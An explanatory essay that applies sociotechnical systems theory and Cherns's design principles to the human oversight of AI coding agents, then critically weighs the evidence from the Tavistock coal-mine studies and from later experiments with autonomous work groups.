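# Designing human work around AI agents with principles from sociotechnical systems theory

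## What is sociotechnical systems theory, and what does overseeing an AI agent involve?

Sociotechnical systems theory, which began in British coal mines around 1950, is a set of ideas about how to design work. Its central claim is that people's jobs and the technology they use depend on each other so closely that an organization should design them together. For most of the theory's history, the technology was a coal-cutting machine, a loom or an office computer. Companies now also give whole tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction between them. This creates the job of checking what the agent does, and someone has to decide what that job involves.

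Sociotechnical systems theory came out of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which a group of therapists and researchers founded in London in 1946. Eric Trist recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that the Institute was training a former miner, Ken Bamforth, for industrial fieldwork. Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners in a new seam swapping jobs and running their own shifts with hardly any supervision, apparently to good effect. Trist and Bamforth published a paper on mining in 1951, and the Australian psychologist Fred Emery later gave the theory much of its general form. They opposed the way engineers settled the technology first and then, in Trist's words, would "design whatever organization the technology seemed to require". This was so common that few people saw it as a choice. Managers assumed that better employment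 conditions or friendlier relations at work would make up for any harm to the workers.

Writers in this tradition divide a work organization into two subsystems. The social subsystem is the people, with their roles, skills, pay, groups and lines of authority. The technical subsystem is the tools, machines, software and procedures that turn inputs into outputs. The border between them is not quite settled. Mumford, a leading British advocate of the theory, counts the structure of work as technical in the history *Socio-Technical Design*, as do Carayon, Hancock and colleagues (2015) in *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*. Roles and authority fit better in the social subsystem, since a manager can change them without changing the machines. Agents blur the border further, because a rule that an agent must get permission before it deletes a file is both a software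 setting and a grant of authority to whoever answers the request.

Joint optimization means choosing the social and technical subsystems together for the best combined result. Let *t* stand for a choice of technology, *s* for a way of organizing the people, and *P*(*t*, *s*) for how well the work goes. Trist opposed the habit of picking the *t* that scores best on engineering grounds and then looking for the *s* that suits it. Joint optimization searches all pairs of *t* and *s*, including the pair the engineers would have reached, so its best pair can never be worse than theirs. This follows from logic alone. A field study can show whether the gain is large, and whether it justifies a slow, expensive search among people who disagree about what *P* should measure.

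Grote, Waefler and colleagues report in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* that sociotechnical design has often been criticized because its practitioners designed the organization around technology that others had already chosen.

### Cherns's principles

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, boiled the tradition down to nine principles. In Mumford's account they come to roughly this:

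1. Compatibility: the process of design matches its aim, so a democratic workplace needs a democratic design process.
2. Minimal critical specification: designers fix in advance what is essential, and no more.
3. The sociotechnical criterion: if people cannot eliminate a variance, they control it as close as possible to where it arises.
4. Multifunctionality: a group has more skills than its daily work requires, so that it can adapt.
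5. Boundary location: the lines between groups fall at natural breaks in the work and do not stop people sharing what they know.
6. Information flow: information goes first to the people who need it in order to act.
7. Support congruence: management's own conduct and its systems of support reinforce the behavior that the design depends on.
8. Design and human values: a good job is reasonably demanding and offers learning, some decisions of one's own, social support, a link to life outside work and a future worth having.
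9. Incompletion: design never stops, because conditions keep changing.

Cherns revised the list in 1987. *The Development of the Principle of Socio-technical Design and its Current Significance* (Morita, 2007) gives a merged version with ten entries, including power and authority. The nine principles all share the aim of joint optimization, which is not itself one of them.

In sociotechnical theory, a variance is a departure from the expected state of the work that can harm the result, such as a sagging mine roof or a line of code that returns the wrong total. The term is unrelated to statistical variance. Under the third principle, also called variance control at source, the people who first encounter a variance detect and correct it where it arises, instead of passing it on to a supervisor or an inspector. Trist set out a procedure for finding where this fails to happen. An analyst identifies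 the key variances, which significantly affect both production and its costs, then draws up a table of how far workers, supervisors and managers control each one. The analyst also identifies which variances come in from neighboring departments or go out to them. Trist made the testable prediction that the more of the key variances a group could control, the better its results and the more satisfied its members would be.

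Under the principle of minimal critical specification, designers should leave the method to those who do the work, but, as Mumford puts it, "the essential must be specified". The principle doesn't define what is essential in a given job, so someone who knows the work has to judge that, and competent people may disagree.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what the principles are for. Mumford names humanizing work and democracy at work as the movement's two most important objectives. Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a short summary for safety practitioners, presents Cherns as arguing from efficiency and reliability rather than morals. The list supports both readings, and its eighth principle is plainly about values. Values give designers a reason to act, but only the claims about reliability can be tested, because they imply that some workplaces will have more failures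 than others.

### A coding agent's task, from request to release

Overseeing an agent means monitoring its work and being able to correct, stop or reject it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, includes in its working definition that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organization has to assign the role to particular people and train them for it. Overseers need enough understanding to see when to act, and enough control to act. If they have the responsibility without that control, they provide only an illusion of oversight. With a coding agent, the overseer may be the developer who typed the request and never thought of that as taking on a second role.

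Suppose that developer works for an online shop, and some customers are complaining that the shop charged them twice.

Before the agent starts work, someone has decided which folders it can change, which commands it can run without permission, and whether it can reach the live customer database or only a copy. The developer may have set these limits that morning, or a security team may have set them for everyone a year ago. The developer then gives the agent a request. "Fix the double charges" leaves nearly every decision to the agent, while a longer request might forbid changes to the refund code or require a test that reproduces the fault. The agent reads the code and may propose a plan, which the developer can amend or reject while a mistake would still waste only a few minutes.

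The agent then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again, possibly for hundreds of steps. When it reaches an action outside its limits, such as installing a new software package, it pauses and asks for permission through an approval prompt. The developer might see the command and a line or two of explanation, and can allow or refuse it. Many tools also let the developer allow every command of that kind from then on. This option is easy to choose, but it changes the agent's limits, and the developer is choosing it in the middle of a job they want to continue. Between prompts, the developer can watch the log of steps and interrupt at any moment, or leave the agent to run unattended.

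The agent then presents its result, normally a plain-language summary and every line it changed. The developer reviews this and can accept it, reject it or send it back. In many teams, a colleague who had no part in the request also reviews the change before it joins the shared code. The change then goes through automated tests and is released, sometimes to a small share of customers first. Someone can still halt the release or restore the old version, but neither refunds customers whom a bad fix has already charged a third time.

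The person overseeing an agent has different information at each point where they can step in. Whoever sets the limits has to guess what errors the agent might make. An approval prompt shows a single action and little of its history. The final review covers everything, but by then the agent may have taken forty steps based on something it misread in the second. Interrupting the agent earlier can help, but only if someone is watching. Other people may also oversee the agent less directly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

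Oversight fails when a harmful action or a wrong result gets past a person whose job was to catch it, or when the person's own intervention causes harm. If the agent makes a mistake and the person catches it, oversight has worked.

### What counts as a prediction

Nine broad principles can explain almost any failure after it has happened. Suppose an agent wipes a database after the developer approved the command. One analyst might blame poor variance control, because the error arose many steps earlier and nobody caught it there. Another might blame the flow of information, because the prompt showed too little. Minimal critical specification could explain the accident in two opposite ways, since the limits may have been too loose and left out something essential, or so tight that the developer was answering fifty prompts an hour and had stopped reading them.

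So the principles need a stricter test. A principle predicts an oversight failure if someone uses it to name a condition for failure beforehand, if failures are more common where that condition holds, and if a rival explanation does not predict the same thing.

Cherns wrote his principles in 1976, long before coding agents existed, so failures of agent oversight could not have influenced them. But someone still has to interpret the principles for agents, by deciding what the source of a variance is when software does the work, or which instructions to an agent are essential. If they decide this after reading the incident report, the principle's age doesn't show that it predicted the failure.

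The requirement that failures be more common rules out most arguments based on incidents alone, because a collection of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well under the same conditions. Suppose that in 80 of 100 known failures, the only check was a review at the end. If 80 percent of all tasks also have only a review at the end, then late review makes no difference to how often tasks fail.

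The obvious rival explanation is inattention, since people who watch a machine that is nearly always right may stop watching closely. Researchers on automation have studied such problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and other fields. Inattention and variance control at source both predict that a bored reviewer will miss errors at the end of a long task. Finding such errors favors neither explanation, because both make them about equally likely. The explanations differ over a reviewer who is fresh and alert but comes in late, because only variance control at source predicts trouble in that case.

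Results from mines and factories are evidence of whether a principle was sound for the work it came from. If it was, that is a reason to try it elsewhere, but it does not show that the principle passes this test for work with AI agents.

Philosophers call fitting a theory to already known facts accommodation, and they have long argued about whether it supports a theory less than successful prediction does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (2023) lists Leibniz, Popper and Kuhn among those who have endorsed such a view, and Mill and Keynes among those who rejected it. Although the skeptics have a point, since when a theory was written down does not change what it implies, the order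 matters in practice with principles as open to interpretation as Cherns's. An analyst who knows the outcome can pick whichever principle, and whichever reading of it, fits. A forecaster has to choose both before the outcome is known, so the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

Sociotechnical researchers have made much the same complaint about their own field. In *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014) questioned whether it was enough to "be wise after the event" and called for more predictive work. One of their examples is a chart of about forty risks to crowds at the London 2012 Olympics. The risks include "lack of leadership" and "inadequate planning and preparation", and the list is so broad that almost any problem would have fit it. Their better example is the National Programme for IT, a huge attempt to computerize England's health service.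 Sociotechnical researchers warned in 2007 that the programme would run into trouble because it had not engaged the clinicians who would use it, had neglected the redesign of roles and processes, and had relied too much on technology to bring about change. Davis and colleagues report that official reviews later found these problems.

The researchers stated the conditions for that forecast and made it in a form that could be proved wrong, which most sociotechnical case studies don't do. But one of the two official reviews that Davis and colleagues cite also dates from 2007, so some of the trouble was probably already visible when the researchers wrote. Davis and colleagues also don't compare the program with similar ones in which clinicians did take part. Someone who knew only the project's size might also have predicted that it would fail.

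## What did the coal-mine studies find, and how strong is their evidence?

Tavistock Institute researchers studied British coal mines from 1949 until the late 1950s. Their most detailed figures come from the Durham coalfield, where they compared teams that did the same work with the same kind of machinery but divided the work differently.

These teams worked longwalls. A longwall is a long, straight face of coal that miners remove strip by strip, so that the whole face moves forward. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two chapters from their 1963 book, describe a unit called a panel, which had two 80-yard faces on either side of a tunnel. Removing one strip from both faces took a cycle of three shifts, and the schedule called for a full cycle every day:

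1. On the cutting shift, cuttermen ran electric machines that sliced a slot beneath the coal. Scufflers cleared out the slot, a driller bored into the face, and explosives broke the coal loose.
2. On the filling shift, fillers shoveled the coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they cleared the face. Hewers dug out the coal at the head of the tunnel with pneumatic picks.
3. On the last shift, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward, while stonemen enlarged and extended the tunnels.

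Each group took over the coal face in whatever state the previous group had left it. The pit raised no coal on the night shift, so a group that fell behind had little time to recover.

Under conventional working, the usual arrangement, each group did one of these jobs and earned its own pay. Cuttermen earned by the yard and lost no pay by leaving some coal in place for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof props would affect the pullers. The pullers left old supports lying in the path of the cutting machine.

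### The Haighmoor seam and the 1951 paper

The miners Bamforth saw swapping jobs at his old colliery worked the Haighmoor seam. Better roof control had made it possible to mine this seam with short faces. The area's general manager devised the technical layout, and the men, with their union's support, proposed who would do what. The men told the researchers they had adapted customs from before mechanization, when a small group took charge of a whole cycle.

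Trist, who recalls his excitement at Bamforth's news, reports low absence, few accidents and high productivity on the Haighmoor faces, but gives no figures. He also says the conventional parts of the same pit did much worse. However, the Haighmoor faces differed in layout as well as organization, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The Divisional Board, which ran the region's mines for the nationalized coal industry, used that difference to argue that self-managing groups might succeed on short faces but would not be feasible on longwalls. According to Trist, the Board also feared losing control to such groups. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print.

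Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, dealt mainly with conventional longwall working. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the paper explored how a change of technology had broken up the miners' social structure. Small groups had once run their own part of the mine from start to finish, which Trist and Bamforth called responsible autonomy. Longwalls replaced these groups with large numbers of men in single-task jobs, whom supervisors had to coordinate. The paper is a qualitative study that interprets the miners' psychological situation and their defenses against it. Such a study can identify a plausible cause of trouble, but it can't show how much more coal the same men would have produced under another arrangement.

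### Fourteen pay groups against one

The researchers needed only one counterexample to refute the Board's claim about longwalls, and they found it in Durham. Durham was the only one of the remaining coalfields where management and the union were both willing to take part. Groups of 40 to 50 men there were already running the three-shift longwall cycle themselves.

The local name for this was composite working. Every man had several skills, the men swapped jobs and shifts, and anyone who finished his task went on to the next one in the cycle. They split the team's earnings equally. A team like this is an autonomous work group, which means it shares a whole task and assigns and regulates its own work.

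Trist and colleagues then compared a composite panel with a conventional one in the same seam at a neighboring pit. Both panels used the same cutting technology and had the same jobs to fill. On the conventional panel, 38 men were divided into 14 groups, and the members of each group shared a wage total, called a pay note. On the composite panel, 41 men shared one pay note and had worked out their own rotation system.

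| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Working time spent off the main cycle | 32% | about 0.5% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles running ahead at that point | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks before losing a cut (failing to complete a scheduled cycle) | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
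| Output per manshift (one man working one shift) | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

Managers had to send the conventional team reinforcements averaging 6 percent a week to get it through its 12 weeks, while the composite team never needed any.

The time spent off the main cycle best explains why the conventional panel struggled. Trist and colleagues judged only 7 of the 32 percentage points unavoidable. They called the other 25 "made work", meaning work that one group created for another. The fillers left an average of 11 percent of the coal on the face, and clearing it made up 43 percent of the pullers' extra work. The pullers spent 62 percent of their time away from their main task, compared with 8 percent for the stonemen, whose job depended much less on what others did. Careless work by a neighboring group was one cause of time away from the main task. Another was that some tasks did not fill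 a shift, so cuttermen, scufflers and the driller each spent 45 percent of their time on other things.

Nobody on the conventional panel objected to made work, because the pit paid extra for it. Deputies, the supervisors closest to the face, had to settle what each group was owed. In one 13-week period this involved 170 separate items on the conventional panel and seven on the composite one. Deputies on the conventional panel had little time left to prevent the next breakdown. Those on the composite panel could attend to safety and supplies, although several felt at first that their jobs had vanished.

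These findings fit the principle of controlling variances at their source. Coal left on the face is a variance, and the fillers on the conventional panel were in the best position to deal with it but had little reason to. The findings also fit the principle of boundary location, since the boundaries between the 14 groups divided a single shared task.

The absence figures are harder to interpret because the two panels worked in different pits. Trist and colleagues argue that a conventional miner who faced a bad roof or heavy stone could get relief only by staying at home, while a composite miner could change places with someone. The composite panel did have fewer absences of every kind: 0.4 percent against 4.3 for no stated reason, 4.6 against 8.9 for sickness and other causes, and 3.2 against 6.8 for accidents. In total, that is 8.2 percent against 20.0. But face workers across the composite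 panel's whole pit were absent for 12 percent of shifts, so that pit already had much better attendance than the conventional panel. If most of the pit's other faces were conventional, a fairer estimate of the benefit is about 4 percentage points instead of nearly 12.

### How much more coal?

The composite panel produced 5.3 tons per manshift, 51 percent more than the conventional panel's 3.5. However, its seam held 26 inches of coal, compared with 21 on the conventional panel, and it had a more effective haulage system for taking coal away from the face. Its men did have to shift more stone, 6 inches compared with an inch and a half.

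Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced at full efficiency, and compared its actual output with that:

- Conventional: 3.5 of a possible 4.5 tons, or 78 percent.
- Composite: 5.3 of a possible 5.6 tons, or 95 percent.

The composite panel did about 22 percent better relative to what its conditions allowed (95/78 ≈ 1.22). Adjusting for conditions therefore removes more than half of the original gap.

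Most of the reduction comes from the allowance for haulage. Without it, the conventional panel was working at 67 percent of its potential, and the gap would be about 42 percent. There is a case for the allowance, because the haulage was poor partly as a result of the mine outgrowing it, which was not the team's fault. But the haulage was also badly maintained, because managers kept taking maintenance men away to rescue faces that had fallen behind. If the bad haulage was caused by conventional working, the allowance hides some of the harm done by that method.

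The comparison also depends on how well the researchers estimated potential output, and they give no margin of error. If the conventional panel could have produced only 4.0 tons instead of 4.5, the composite advantage falls from 22 percent to 8 percent. At about 3.7 tons, it disappears. An error that large seems unlikely, but the 22 percent figure is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

In his 1981 summary, Trist wrote that output was "25 percent higher" than on a comparison face that was similar in every respect except work organization. That figure is close to the adjusted one, but the panels were not that similar. If they had been, the researchers would not have needed to adjust the results, and the advantage would have been 51 percent. Trist also wrote that accidents, sickness and absenteeism "were cut in half". That roughly matches the gap between the panels, but "cut" suggests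 that one team improved after a change, whereas the researchers compared two different teams.

### One face of each kind

Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one conventional face with one composite face. They defended this by appealing to the idea of a crucial experiment, in which the result depends on how closely the conditions match, not on the number of cases. They claimed to have established the direction of the effect, "if not the magnitude". They expected the best conventional faces to outproduce the worst composite ones.

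This defense works when an experimenter can make two conditions identical except for one thing. In Durham the conditions differed so much that correcting for the differences removed more than half of the gap in output. The many weeks of records give a reliable picture of those two panels, but they don't show how much one conventional panel usually differs from another. Nobody at Durham knew the usual difference, and if it is 20 percent, then a gap of 22 percent between two panels is weak evidence about organization.

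Composite working did not succeed everywhere. Trist and colleagues mention another panel where the team failed to become self-regulating and the colliery manager had to be closely involved. The same manager said he hardly knew he had the successful faces in his pit.

Some facts count in the study's favor. These were ordinary production faces, not special trials, so the novelty of taking part in an experiment probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers don't seem to have picked an unusually bad conventional panel, since the undermanager and colliery manager had recommended its seam as a normal, regular producer. When managers saw the results, they tried to explain them away by saying that several faces there were close to the edge of the workable area, so the pit had spent little on them. The researchers visited newer faces some months later and found less disruption from outside.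 The fillers were still leaving coal behind, but less of it and less often. This suggests that made work was a real feature of conventional working, and that the panel in the study may have had more of it than some others.

Differences between the men could also explain the results. Members of the composite team had chosen one another, and they may have left out men who were weak, careless or often absent. Trist and colleagues matched the panels on geology and technology, but they don't report the men's ages, health or earlier attendance. Managers also had good reason to keep the composite panel's equipment in order, because that panel and the one next to it were supposed to produce half of the pit's coal with a fifth of its face workers. Trist and colleagues credit the excellent maintenance there to the time that a self-regulating team freed up for its managers, and both explanations may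 be true.

### Was it the organization or the pay?

The most serious rival explanation is pay. On the conventional panel, a group that left work for others lost no pay, and the group that cleared it up earned extra. The composite team received a fixed minimum wage that covered any extra tasks, plus an output bonus that made up 42 percent of possible earnings, so a filler who left coal on the face reduced his own bonus. This change alone could explain the end of made work, without any effect from skills, rotation or autonomy. John Kelly later raised a similar objection to sociotechnical experiments in general.

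Pay can't easily explain everything, however. The composite panel finished 22 percent of its filling shifts ahead of schedule. The conventional panel was never ahead, because a group that finished early was not allowed to start on the next group's task. A shared bonus would give the men a reason to carry on, but they would still need the skills and permission to do the next task.

Another of the Tavistock mining studies gives some evidence about bonuses. In the East Midlands, area manager W. V. Sheppard was developing a method of continuous mining in which groups of 20 to 25 multiskilled men did every job on a single shift. All earned the same day wage, with no bonus. Trist reports that productivity and satisfaction were "unusually and consistently high". If so, such teams can do well without a bonus, although the mining method was also new and Trist gives no figures for comparison. The union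 then negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment, which split the groups. Bonuses for various classes of workers divided them further, and within a year or two conventional working had returned.

Sociotechnical designers could accept all this and reply that pay belongs to the social subsystem, so a team with shared tasks and separate pay is badly designed, and the Durham result is about the whole package. This is a fair defense of joint optimization and fits the principle of support congruence, but designers who make it can't claim to know which parts of the package mattered. The panels differed in skills, job boundaries, authority and pay all at once, so the comparison can't show whether variance control at source would have reduced made work if the 14 pay notes had stayed in place.

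### Two composite panels under heavier work

Trist and colleagues also compared two composite panels that shared a pay agreement. The panels were adjacent in the same pit and used the same technology and haulage, and the researchers judged the two teams equally qualified and experienced. In both teams, the men had chosen their teammates and divided their pay equally. One of the two, No. 2 Panel, was also the composite panel in the comparison with conventional working, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

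The teams had organized themselves differently. On No. 1 Panel, each face had its own team, and most men stuck to one main task and one workplace. The men on No. 2 Panel treated both faces as one job and rotated through filling, pulling and stonework every two weeks, with longer spells of cutting. No. 1 was a composite panel with some conventional practices, and the researchers expected it to do slightly worse.

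No. 2 Panel did better than No. 1, though not by much in output. Both produced about 5.3 tons per manshift, and together they lost only 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles in 20 months. The researchers also measured completeness, the percentage of the expected coal that a panel actually produced, given the height of the coal, the length of the face and the distance advanced. They divided the 20 months into four periods of about five months each. In the first three, completeness stayed above 93 percent on No. 1 Panel and above 95 percent on No. 2. In the last, it fell to 87 and 90 percent. The difference between the panels was worth 20 to 30 tons of coal a week.

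That last period put both teams under strain. The coal was getting thinner and the stone, which weighs almost twice as much, was getting thicker. Managers ordered a deeper cut to keep up production. The men also had less time at the face in each shift, a loss equal to taking two men off a team of 41. Each filler had to handle 17.5 tons per shift, but the bonus counted only the coal.

On No. 1 Panel, the rate of one-day absences doubled. The increase came from one-day sickness and from accidents, while absence without a reason did not change significantly. On No. 2 Panel, one-day absences barely changed. Over the whole study, absence averaged 10 percent on No. 1 and 8 percent on No. 2.

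Trist and colleagues attribute this to how the teams shared difficult work. On No. 1, a man whose workplace became difficult mostly had to cope alone. Men on No. 2 changed places more than twice as often, so the worst jobs didn't always fall to the same people. When conditions became dangerous, the No. 2 men rotated less freely. They stopped sending substitutes to cut, pull or work under bad roof, and kept the most experienced men in the most important jobs.

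Pay was the same on both panels, so it can't explain these differences. This is therefore better evidence for multifunctionality than anything in the comparison with conventional working. A group with more skills than its daily work required could adapt when the work changed. The effect on absence was substantial, while output rose only slightly because output per manshift was already close to its limit.

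The researchers went further and said that the results showed "unequivocally" that conventional features had held No. 1 Panel back. They argued that the gap in completeness appeared too regularly to be due to chance. That regularity rules out a few lucky months, but not a lasting difference between the teams. The men had picked their own teammates, and a stronger or more cooperative team would also have a small advantage month after month. The comparison also covers only two panels. However, No. 2 Panel had somewhat rougher conditions, so easier work doesn't explain its lead.

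How the panels handled delays raises a problem for variance control at source. When a shift on No. 1 Panel inherited a late cycle, its men insisted on catching up before they handed over the face. They came close to following the principle strictly, since they refused to pass a problem on, but the effort wore them out. The men on No. 2 Panel were willing to let two or three shifts pass before the cycle was back on schedule, because they had worked all the shifts and knew what each could reasonably do. They also deliberately kept one face slightly ahead of the other and concentrated their lost cuts on the face that was behind.

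So the more successful team sometimes passed its problems on. This fits the principle if the whole team counts as the source, since the delay never left the group responsible for it. But that depends on where an analyst draws the boundary, which Cherns's wording does not settle. Fillers on the conventional panel also left work for the next shift, but they left it to a separate group, without agreement, and lost nothing by doing so.

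The panels are also a test of minimal critical specification. Management specified which jobs the men had to fill and let each team decide who would fill them. The two teams chose different arrangements, and the one chosen by the men on No. 1 Panel served them worse. They still did far better than the conventional panel, but letting the men choose their method did not guarantee that they would find the best one.

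## Did autonomous work groups succeed in other workplaces, and why?

The Durham miners had set up their composite teams before any researcher arrived, and the comparisons there cover only a few panels in one coalfield. From 1953 onward, researchers and companies introduced autonomous groups in workplaces that had never had them, which allows a better test. Workers generally liked the groups. Output rose in some places and stayed flat in others, and people still disagree about why it rose where it did.

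### The weaving sheds of Ahmedabad

A. K. Rice, another Tavistock researcher, first visited the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, in 1953. The company employed 9,000 people and had put automatic looms into one of its weaving sheds, where each worker had a narrow, repetitive task. According to Trist, Rice only mentioned, through an interpreter, the idea of a group of workers taking charge of a group of looms. The workers came back the next day with their own plan and asked management to let them try it. They also negotiated a progressive payment scheme, presumably one in which pay rose with output.

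In *Semi-Autonomous Work Teams*, a doctoral thesis reviewing research on such groups, Charles (2000) describes the study as a comparison between teams responsible for banks of looms and the existing production lines. The teams did so well in performance and morale that workers on the existing lines began to form groups on their own initiative. Trist also says the results "surpassed expectations", and the company later extended group working to its non-automatic sheds. Neither Trist nor Charles gives figures.

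There is better evidence that the workers wanted to keep the system. The Communist Party of India took offense at the experiment and brought members into the city to agitate against it. Opponents threatened the workers' families and tried to set Hindus against Muslims, but the workers stood by the new system. Their reason could equally have been higher pay or more control over their work.

Eric Miller, a Tavistock colleague of Rice's, published a follow-up in 1975. Performance and satisfaction in the automatic sheds were still high after about two decades of group working, far too long for novelty to explain. The non-automatic sheds, however, had gradually gone back to conventional working. Training had lapsed, new middle managers knew little about how the groups had begun, and senior managers were busy with marketing and diversification.

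Senior managers ran both kinds of shed, so their distraction can't explain why only the non-automatic sheds drifted back. The sheds' histories may explain it better. Automatic looms had already disrupted the old way of working when Rice arrived, while non-automatic weaving had hardly changed since the company's founding 75 years earlier. When support for the groups weakened, the non-automatic weavers had a familiar routine to return to. This is a guess from a single company, but it fits the idea of joint optimization.

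Group working did not spread to Ahmedabad's other mills either. When Trist asked the leader of the textile union about this in 1976, he replied that the other owners did not want to share power.

### Four experiments in Norway

In 1962, the left wing of Norway's trade union movement began to demand workers' control of industry. The national confederations of employers and unions jointly asked a research institute under Einar Thorsrud to look into it, and Thorsrud brought in Emery and Trist. They first studied companies that already had workers' representatives on their boards. These representatives made no difference to performance or alienation on the shop floor, so the researchers proposed that workers take part directly in decisions about their own jobs.

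This led to four field experiments in different industries. Engelstad (online 2022) supervised one at the Hunsfos pulp and paper mill from 1964 to 1967 and describes it in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*. His team analyzed the mill before and after the change using a variance matrix, a table that shows how a deviation at one stage of a process affects later stages. Papermaking was well suited to testing variance control at source because a fault in the pulp can persist into the finished paper.

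Three of the four experiments lasted, but the researchers wrongly predicted that other Norwegian firms would copy them. The idea spread in Sweden instead, where Trist counts between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects by 1973. Young Swedes were refusing the dullest jobs by staying away or quitting, so employers needed to make those jobs more attractive. The Swedish projects therefore show that employers expected better jobs to help them keep staff, but not that better jobs got more work done.

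Norway's three lasting experiments also had unusually good conditions. Joint committees picked likely plants, and the researchers then visited each one to check that it was suitable and that people there would cooperate. The experiments might have gone very differently in an ordinary factory whose managers and union distrusted each other.

### The Rushton mine

The best-documented American project took place at Rushton, a coal mine in Pennsylvania. In 1973, the presidents of the mine and of the United Mine Workers agreed to sponsor an 18-month trial, and the Ford Foundation paid for an independent evaluation by Paul Goodman of Carnegie-Mellon University. Goodman (1980), in *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's*, describes what changed in the experimental section of the mine:

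- Crews took over responsibility for daily production, and foremen concentrated on safety and planning.
- Every man was expected to learn the other jobs in his crew, and could change jobs without the bidding process that the union contract normally required.
- Everyone earned the top rate for the crew.
- Two support men, who laid track and moved supplies, joined the six production men permanently. Other sections got such help only when they needed it.
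- The miners received training in safety law, ventilation and roof control.
- Managers judged performance by the whole section, so that crews on different shifts had less reason to compete.

Goodman found that over three years productivity rose slightly, safety practices improved, and workers gained skills and more positive attitudes. Trist, who belonged to the team that ran the project, gives a much more favorable account. He describes the results as comparable to the earlier British ones for both productivity and safety, and his figure for the productivity gain in Durham was 25 percent.

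The extra men make it hard to credit even the slight gain to autonomy. A section with two permanent support workers should move more coal than one that has to wait for them, regardless of who directs the work. Training and higher pay may have helped too. If the whole package produced only a slight gain, autonomy probably contributed little to production at Rushton, unless another part of the package was holding output back.

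The company opened a second autonomous section but failed to extend the system to the whole mine. Miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those in it. Trist recalls that experienced men bid for places on the second section but withdrew at the last moment to stay with a foreman they liked, who later left them. Some inexperienced recruits got the places instead and received the top rate of pay. No one had broken the seniority rules, but the resulting quarrel split the union.

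Goodman saw similar conflicts in other American projects. They arose because a trial in one part of an organization gives some union members benefits that the others lack. When he followed up projects that had started at least five years earlier, at least 75 percent no longer functioned, including all of those in unionized workplaces. The projects ended because sponsors left, nobody trained new workers in the system, and rewards such as greater responsibility became less attractive. Lapsed training and the departure of people who understood the project had also undone group working in Ahmedabad's non-automatic sheds.

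A high closure rate does not prove that the groups performed badly, because a successful project can still end for political reasons. But companies are reluctant to give up something that makes them a lot of money, so if most of these projects had raised output by a fifth, more of them would probably have continued after their sponsors left.

### Comparisons with traditional groups

Later researchers relied more on quasi-experiments, which compare changed and unchanged groups without randomly assigning people to them. In a particularly informative one, published in 1986, Toby Wall and colleagues compared employees in autonomous and traditional groups at a confectionery manufacturer for long enough to see which effects lasted.

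The groups had a lasting effect on intrinsic job satisfaction, meaning satisfaction with the work itself rather than with pay and conditions. Wall and colleagues found no effect on motivation, commitment, mental health or work performance. The company became more productive, but only because it needed fewer supervisors. *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign* (Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) points out that the savings came from lower indirect labor costs, which are the wages of people who don't make the product themselves. More employees also left.

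In the confectionery plant, people enjoyed the work more, but neither their motivation nor their performance improved. This conflicts with the usual argument that control over their work makes people more motivated and therefore more productive. A sociotechnical designer could still count the result as a success, because groups that regulate themselves should need less supervision. These groups apparently did, since they performed as well without supervisors as others did with them.

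The higher turnover makes the satisfaction result a little less certain. If the people who left disliked group working, average satisfaction would rise even if nobody's opinion had improved. The effect was large and consistent with other studies, so departures are unlikely to explain all of it.

John Cordery and colleagues (1991) compared autonomous groups at a new mineral-processing plant with employees at traditionally managed sites. The groups had higher job satisfaction and commitment, but this advantage faded with time. They also had higher absence and turnover. In Durham, the composite teams had much lower absence, and sociotechnical writers often treat attendance as one of the main benefits of group working. Cordery's comparison shows that autonomy doesn't reliably lower absence, but it doesn't prove that the groups caused the absences, because a new plant also differs from an old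 one in its location, equipment and recruits.

The results were better at a telecommunications company, where Susan Cohen and Gerald Ledford (1994) compared self-managing teams with traditionally managed ones. Members of the self-managing teams were more satisfied and had more positive attitudes, and the teams received higher performance ratings. Ratings are weaker evidence than output, because raters who know that a team manages itself may expect more of it or like the idea. Still, the teams did office and service work rather than mining or weaving, so the result broadens the range of workplaces where such groups seem to have done some good.

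Charles surveyed employees of a manufacturing company three times over nineteen months, as it introduced nine semi-autonomous teams. Jobs, supervision and cooperation improved at first, but some of the gains later declined. Managers had meanwhile reshuffled the membership of some teams, a power that limited the teams' autonomy. Employees who were reshuffled kept more of the gains in cooperation and in the range of tasks they did, but lost more in motivation, satisfaction and well-being. Charles suspects that the reshuffle weakened belief in the teams even among employees it did not directly affect.

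In both Wall's and Cordery's studies, the employees who joined autonomous groups also received new training, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the training. Morgeson and colleagues separated the effect of autonomous groups from that of training in a longitudinal quasi-experiment, and they also examined whether the rest of the organization made a difference. They looked at effort, use of skills and problem solving.

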